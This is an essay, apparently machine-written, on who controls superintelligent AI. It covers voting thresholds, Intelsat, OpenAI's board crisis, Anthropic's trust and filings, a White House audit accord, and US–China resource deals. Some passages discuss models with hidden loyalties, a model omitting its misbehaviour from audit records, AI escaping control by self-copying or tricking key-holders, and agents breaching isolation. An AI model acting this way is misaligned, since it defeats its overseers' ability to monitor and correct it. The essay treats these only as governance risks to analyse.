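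But the essay's argument need not assume that rulers will become wiser. In the discussion that followed, the author argued more simply that a ruler who cares even slightly more about people's happiness than their suffering need only tell the system to make their lives better. This is a stronger argument, but "better" would mean whatever the ruler thought it meant. A religious or ideological ruler could sincerely try to help people by changing what they believed or whom they loved.

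### The danger of many rivals

The essay also argues that spreading superintelligence widely would be worse. The earlier forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes the problem as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

Suppose two people each control a system that can improve itself and invent weapons. If both hold back, each has an outcome worth 50. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 90 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 20. Each person therefore does better by attacking, getting 90 rather than 50 if the other holds back and 20 rather than 0 if the other attacks. Countries that deal with each other for decades can punish an attack later, but here the first attacker would probably win outright, so nobody could retaliate.

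These numbers assume that the attacker can win. The critic in the debate thinks this is unlikely, because everyone else's technology advances too. Someone's AI might design a virus in a basement, but other people's AI could find a cure. Police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone, and large weapons would be easier to detect. The essay's author replies that the defence has to work against every kind of weapon. If AI made 20 new kinds possible and there was a 95% chance of a good defence against each, the chance of a good defence against all 20 would be 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

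Suppose that 1% of people would use such a system to cause a catastrophe. If one person chosen at random has the only system, the risk is 1%. If 100 people have one each, the chance that at least one of them attacks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. But the others may be able to stop an attack, whereas nobody could stop someone who had the only system. Spreading the systems is safer only if the defenders stop more than about 99% of attackers.

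However, the sole ruler would be whoever won the contest for power, rather than a person chosen at random, and that contest may favour ruthless people. If the winner has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the defenders need to stop only about 90% of attackers. The choice depends on how well defence works and who is likely to win the contest, and there is little evidence about either. The calculation also treats a tyranny and an attack as equally bad, but people might recover from some attacks and could not recover from a permanent tyranny.

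Distributing power widely might also end up concentrating it. To make sure nobody was secretly building a better system or a new weapon, someone would have to watch every large computer and many factories. As equipment became smaller and cheaper, the monitoring would have to become more intrusive, and whoever ran it would have enormous power over everyone else. This resembles Carlsmith's worry about an authority strong enough to restrain the locusts.

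80,000 Hours agrees that a single developer would have less reason to neglect safety, and that fewer people would be able to make biological weapons. It replies that people could reduce these risks in other ways, including regulation, agreements between countries and better alignment methods. Trying to become the sole holder could also be dangerous, because competitors have more reason to cut corners or attack each other before it is too late if the winner takes everything. The post about the prisoner's dilemma supports this concern, because it predicts that the first groups to control such systems would probably try to stop everyone else from getting them, even if that was risky.

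### Few systems under wide political control

Distinguishing how many AI systems exist from how many people decide what they do resolves much of the dispute. Most people who use advanced AI today already have access to it without controlling it. A company runs the model, sets its limits and can refuse requests for help with weapons, while millions of customers use it for other things.

The middle proposal keeps the number of superintelligent systems small, which would limit the spread of weapons, and gives many people a say in the systems' goals, so that decisions aren't left to one ruler. For example, a legislature could vote on a system's priorities, or the system could consult an AI representative for each voter. If two countries had one system each and 100 million voters shared control of each system equally, the index would be 0.5 for the systems and 0.000000005 for the votes.

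In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar supported giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A parliament with its own system could check what the executive's advisers told it. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the most advanced capabilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise sharing them with several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors.

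Even a small group might be safer than one person. The LessWrong essay suggests that a superintelligence could serve such a group by roughly averaging its members' wishes, which would reduce the influence of one horrible member. But a weighted sum can give everything to the party with a weight of 0.51, as in the example of the two companies that shared computing time. The group would also need some way to protect the other members, such as a guaranteed minimum for each.

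The riskiest period would probably be before the voters had any control. A few executives or officials would supervise the system's training, and they could give it a hidden loyalty that later votes would not remove. Putting the government in charge of the project would make it harder for a company's executives to do this but easier for officials. 80,000 Hours gives the same warning about government oversight in general. Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties during training if they had the kind of access that the three successful teams had.

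## Can institutions hold a chosen division of control in place?

An auditor who finds a hidden loyalty in an AI system can prevent harm only if someone has the authority to stop the system's release. Institutions mainly divide authority by giving each party a share of the vote, giving some parties a veto, or giving each party a domain of matters that it decides alone.

Suppose a hospital, a developer and a regulator oversee a diagnostic system. They could have 40, 35 and 25 votes and decide by majority. They could each have a veto, so that the system runs only if all three agree. Or the hospital could choose which patients the system is used for, the developer could maintain the software and the regulator could set the safety limits.

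Only the vote gives each party a percentage, and those percentages are misleading because any two of the three parties can win, whatever their percentages. A veto lets a party block a change but not choose an alternative. A party with its own domain can make decisions within it, but the others may dispute where its boundaries lie. For example, a developer that rewrites the software to work only for adults has also made a decision about patients.

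### How many can act and how many can block

Many organisations require k of n key-holders to agree before acting. Any k of them can therefore act, and any n − k + 1 can block action by refusing, because only k − 1 are left. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it takes three people to act and three to block, while under a 4-of-5 rule it takes four to act but only two to block.

Suppose five people decide whether a company may release an AI model, and each independently has a 10% chance of judging wrongly, whether the model is harmful or safe:

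| Rule | Needed to act | Needed to block | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring more key-holders to agree makes them less likely to act when they shouldn't, but more likely to fail to act when they should. Which mistake matters more depends on what happens if they do nothing. If four of five must agree to release a model, two cautious people can keep it off the market, but if the same rule applies to switching it off, two reckless people can keep it running. An organisation that wants caution in both cases needs a high threshold for starting the system and a low one for stopping it.

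The figures also assume that the five people judge independently. If two key-holders were copies of one AI model and always decided alike, that model could block anything under the 4-of-5 rule on its own.

### The right to decide and the information to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a manager and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The manager succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

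If the manager finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate does, he proposes his favourite. She accepts it, provided their interests are close enough that his favourite is likely to be better for her than doing nothing. If neither finds out, nothing happens. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability

(1 − E) × e

Suppose a board has the right to decide everything but learns enough to judge only 20% of the time, while an AI agent knows which option it prefers 90% of the time. The agent's choice prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, the board's in 20%, and in the other 8% neither knows enough to act.

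The board could investigate more, but Aghion and Tirole point out that a subordinate who expects the manager to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. If E rises to 0.6 and e falls to 0.5, the subordinate decides only 20% of cases, but the share in which nobody knows enough rises from 8% to 20%. An AI agent might go on working just as hard, in which case the main drawback would be the time the board spends investigating.

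A formal division of rights can stay the same while the side with better information takes over most of the decisions. The division can also fail because the people with the formal right need others to cooperate.

### Intelsat

Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite system, combined weighted votes with partial vetoes. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

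The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the first agreements in 1964. Their votes depended on how much they were likely to use the satellites, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The US began with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on new members' votes kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Europeans, with about 31.4%, could block a decision if they all refused. But for budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan could then provide it, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions.

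In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously. The US also had influence beyond its votes, because COMSAT, a company the US government had created, managed the system. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this role probably gave the US more real authority than its votes did.

The arrangement's main test came when the members renegotiated it. The US had obtained favourable terms quickly in 1964 by promising to agree on permanent ones later, by which time everybody expected its technological lead to have shrunk. The new agreements took effect in 1973, after two thirds of the members had signed. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the US used the satellites, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself over the next few years.

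The strongest member gave up its majority through a procedure it had accepted nine years earlier. But it had already got most of what it wanted. It had chosen the type of satellite, reached developing countries before the Soviet Union did and won a propaganda victory. The organisation lasted only as long as it was useful to its members. After the Cold War ended and fibre-optic cables took much of its business, the members privatised it in 2001.

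Forethought acknowledges that an AGI project might develop differently. If the American lead grew over time, the US would have less reason to trade later influence for early control. Its allies would also start with more leverage than they had in the 1960s, because advanced chips depend on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. A country that can withhold something essential has a kind of veto whatever the voting rules are, but loses it once others can make the thing themselves or have stockpiled enough.

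A more detailed proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, aims for a project that has a monopoly on AGI but also makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. It would tie votes to investment and give the US 52%. If a simple majority decided everything, the other members would have no power over the outcome, so supermajority rules and their physical control of some of the computers would have to protect them.

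### OpenAI's board

OpenAI's directors had a clear formal right to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI was then a non-profit organisation that controlled a business, and the investors in the business had no vote on who ran it. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors used this right to dismiss Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

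Together, the employees and Microsoft had a veto that was not in any of the organisation's rules. They had not voted on anything, but they prevailed because OpenAI was worth little without its staff, and the staff could work elsewhere.

The directors gave little explanation for their decision and had no lasting replacement ready. A board that had prepared its case and talked to the staff first might have kept enough of them to continue, so the episode does not prove that a board can never dismiss a popular chief executive. But a plan that depends on employees' support gives them some of the control, regardless of how the charter divides it.

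OpenAI later planned to end the non-profit's control over the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal powers over the change. In a restructuring completed that October, the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft received about 27% of the shares but no right to appoint or remove directors.

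The attorneys general did better than the board did in 2023, perhaps because OpenAI could not replace them or offer them jobs elsewhere. The company needed them not to oppose its restructuring, and it could not change the state laws that gave them their powers. The Foundation's right to remove directors has the same weakness as the old board's right to dismiss Altman, because employees could still threaten to leave.

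### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic gives control over its board to people who do not share in its profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026 the company filed to sell shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), a special class of shares lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors.

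The company's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders have the other 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Even if they all agree, they can't outvote the founders, just as the members for Oyster Bay, Glen Cove and Long Beach couldn't have changed the outcome under the quota Banzhaf assumed.

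Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the 50.1%. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them control it. Blocking a decision also takes four, because if only three object, the other four can still pass it.

The trust and the founders thus have separate domains. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, by itself. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, it can only choose directors, who would then have to dismiss him. Amodei is also a director and one of the seven founders.

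The trust's durability depends on who can change its powers. When Anthropic set it up, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could override the trustees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the required supermajority would increase over time, because the need for commitment would grow as the technology became more powerful. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* on Longterm Wiki, a database that relies on AI systems to check its facts, the requirement rose from 75% to 85% of the voting power in November 2025. If so, the share of votes needed to block such a change fell from just over 25% to just over 15%.

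Those figures describe the rules before the sale of shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees other than the founders receive a class of shares that can vote only on certain matters. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given its founders and staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used informally in 2023. That might prevent a similar crisis, because everyone would know in advance who could win. But the trust would keep its control over the board only as long as either the founders or the employees wanted it to.

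The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that, under the filing, the board will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists. Anyone who wanted to replace two thirds of the directors would then have to win elections in two different years. If the trust's shares passed to someone who did not care about the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules about its public purpose.

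Those rules require the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit. This resembles a weighted sum of goals without the weights. A director could give profit a weight of 0.1 or 0.9 and claim either way to have balanced the three. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes this freedom as wiggle room and pressure for profits as a likely test of the company's promise.

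No public dispute has yet tested the trust as the events of 2023 tested OpenAI's board. It may not face one soon, since Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them remain. He also thinks the trustees look more like people who could ensure good corporate management than specialists in AI safety. If so, the trustees might notice an accounting scandal more easily than a model with a hidden loyalty.

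### Evaluators and auditors

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed three steps for controlling the speed of AI development. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will not take the other steps unless the whole industry does.

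Evaluators inside a company could reduce the gap between formal and real authority. An outsider who could talk to several teams at OpenAI might have connected the warning signs that the company missed before the attack on Hugging Face.

Access gives evaluators information, but not a vote or a veto. If they think a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, they can only try to persuade it or, if their contracts allow, tell the public or a regulator. The company also made the commitment itself and could withdraw it. Evaluators would have more influence if a company had to publish their objections, or if a regulator could delay a release because of them.

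Later that month, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it has four layers. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee reviews the auditors' reports.

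If the internal team, the auditor and the committee each missed 20% of problems independently, only 0.2³ = 0.8% would get past all three. But if they all relied on the same records, and a model had left its misbehaviour out of those records, they would all miss it.

The accord has no legal force. It has no penalties, no agency to supervise the companies and no rules on what an auditor must test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells assessments of this kind and might benefit from stricter standards, but the question is reasonable when a company can choose and pay its own auditor.

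On 3 December, the administration and the companies set the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by then. These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its promise, but there is still no penalty for breaking it.

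Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. A federal group called the Super Intelligence Force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Mondaq defends the approach on the grounds that companies know more about their systems than regulators do, and that detailed technical rules could soon be out of date. Independent tests can change as the technology changes. These are good reasons to use auditors, but they don't justify leaving the auditors' findings without legal consequences. Financial auditors also adapt their tests to each company, and the law can still punish a company that publishes false accounts.

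### Agreeing on shares before anyone is ahead

Companies and countries are more likely to accept limits on their power while they don't know which of them will end up with the most. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China to share future resources, made before either has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take nearly everything.

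In its example, each country now controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. With a deal, each gets 5,000. Both countries have logarithmic utility, so each tenfold increase is worth the same to them. If a country's chance of winning is p, the guaranteed amount that it would value as highly as the contest is

10,000ᵖ × 1¹⁻ᵖ = 10,000ᵖ

At even odds this is √10,000 = 100 units. Each country should therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100, and the deal offers fifty times as much.

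The benefit shrinks as the odds become more uneven. The last column below is what remains of the 10,000 units after each country has received the least it would accept:

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left over to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | 9,353 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
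| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

In every row, some deal is better for both sides than the contest. But an equal split works only if neither side's chance of winning is above about 92%, because 10,000 to the power of 0.92 is close to 5,000. Above that, the side more likely to win would ask for more than half.

This deal works like insurance, because both parties dislike risk. Unlike Alice and Bob's bet on the colour of a cake, it does not require them to disagree about the odds. If their utilities were linear, the contest at even odds would be worth 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 5,000.5 units to each, slightly more than the deal, so both would refuse the deal. A government that cared only about winning outright would also refuse. The case for an early agreement therefore depends on what the leaders of both countries want, which may differ from what their citizens want.

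Forethought also argues that the survival of two powers would be better for everyone else. Neither power could impose one set of values on the whole future, and anyone unsure which values are right should prefer that to betting everything on one set. The two powers could later make further trades, each conceding what matters more to the other.

The main argument against locking in an agreement is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people had little experience of shares and were struggling with very high inflation, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little money, and a small number of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. If AI did all the work, people who sold their claims to future resources too early might have no way to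 earn them back.

The two powers might also divide up resources that other countries have a claim to. In the example, they split all 10,000 units between themselves. Supporters can reply that a single winner would probably have left other countries nothing too, but if those countries get nothing either way, that is a reason to include them in the agreement.

Forethought suggests several safeguards, mostly for deals between individuals. People could be required to show that they understand a deal before making it, and an impartial court or AI system could later cancel a deal that had been clearly unwise from the start. A cap could also limit losses. For example, if nobody could commit more than 10% of their eventual claim, even the worst deal would leave them with 90%.

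Governments could instead agree for a limited period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a party that expects to be stronger at the renewal has an incentive to wait for better terms, and both sides may race to strengthen their positions beforehand. Renegotiation went smoothly at Intelsat partly because the strongest member expected to become weaker. If a lead in AI tends to grow, a temporary agreement could expire when the weaker side needs it most.

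Forethought favours early deals between great powers, although it considers them the hardest kind to achieve. The case is stronger for agreements that guarantee each side a minimum than for agreements that settle how to use every resource. A guaranteed minimum removes most of the risk of losing everything and leaves more decisions to later people, who will know more.

### If the overseer becomes the weaker party

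An agreement is of little use if the side that pulls ahead can ignore it. No court can enforce a deal between the US and China, and sanctions or a bad reputation would hardly deter a country about to gain control of nearly everything.

One solution is to prevent either side from getting that far ahead. Both could grow at the same rate, inspect each other and retaliate against small violations. Suppose that each country gains 5 units a year under the deal. If one cheats, it gains 8 units in the first year and then 2 a year after the other retaliates. If d is how much it values a unit next year compared with a unit now, it keeps to the deal when

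5/(1 − d) ≥ 8 + 2d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 0.5. Even a fairly impatient country would cooperate. But if cheating made it so strong that the other could not retaliate, it would gain 8 every year, and no amount of patience would make cooperation worthwhile.

This method therefore works only if cheating is visible and no single violation can be decisive. Satellites and inspectors could count missiles for the nuclear treaties between the US and the Soviet Union, but Forethought fears that a country could secretly build up the key technologies for a breakaway. It notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so each side stayed vulnerable to the other. AI powers might likewise agree to preserve a way to disable each other's systems.

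Legal rights have a similar limit inside a country. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust can choose directors because Delaware law recognises their choice. The law would bind even a very rich company unless it could dictate to the government or do without courts, banks, electricity and chips. The embedded evaluators and the White House accord would fail much sooner, because a company could stop cooperating whenever it liked.

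None of these rights would directly restrain an AI system that had escaped the company's control. If the trust elected new directors and they ordered a shutdown, the order would still depend on the system complying. A technical rule could help, such as requiring three of five people to supply their keys before the computers will run a model. This rule would not depend on the model's willingness to obey, but it would fail if the model had copied itself to other computers or tricked three of the key-holders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got past barriers meant to isolate them, and they were much weaker than a superintelligence would be.

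Defenders of early agreements answer that AI could make promises easier to enforce. Each country could put its weapons under AI systems that would retaliate against cheating even when its leaders no longer wanted to. It could also install systems that would damage its own resources if it broke the deal. But each side would have to check that the other's systems worked this way, and a system with a hidden loyalty could pass inspection. An automatic system might also mistake an accident for an attack.

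The two countries could also build an impartial military together, run by AI systems that enforce the deal against both of them. People have never managed to create a world police force, partly because whoever captured it would rule everyone else. Forethought thinks a jointly designed AI could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

Such an enforcer would have to be stronger than either country, so neither could correct it if its designers had made a mistake. The countries would have to solve alignment before relying on it. They could reduce the danger by gradually merging some functions, as European states did with trade and currency, so that each came to depend on the other before either had an overwhelming lead. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of these methods would work, but accepts that political leaders may find the most promising ones too strange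 and untested to use.
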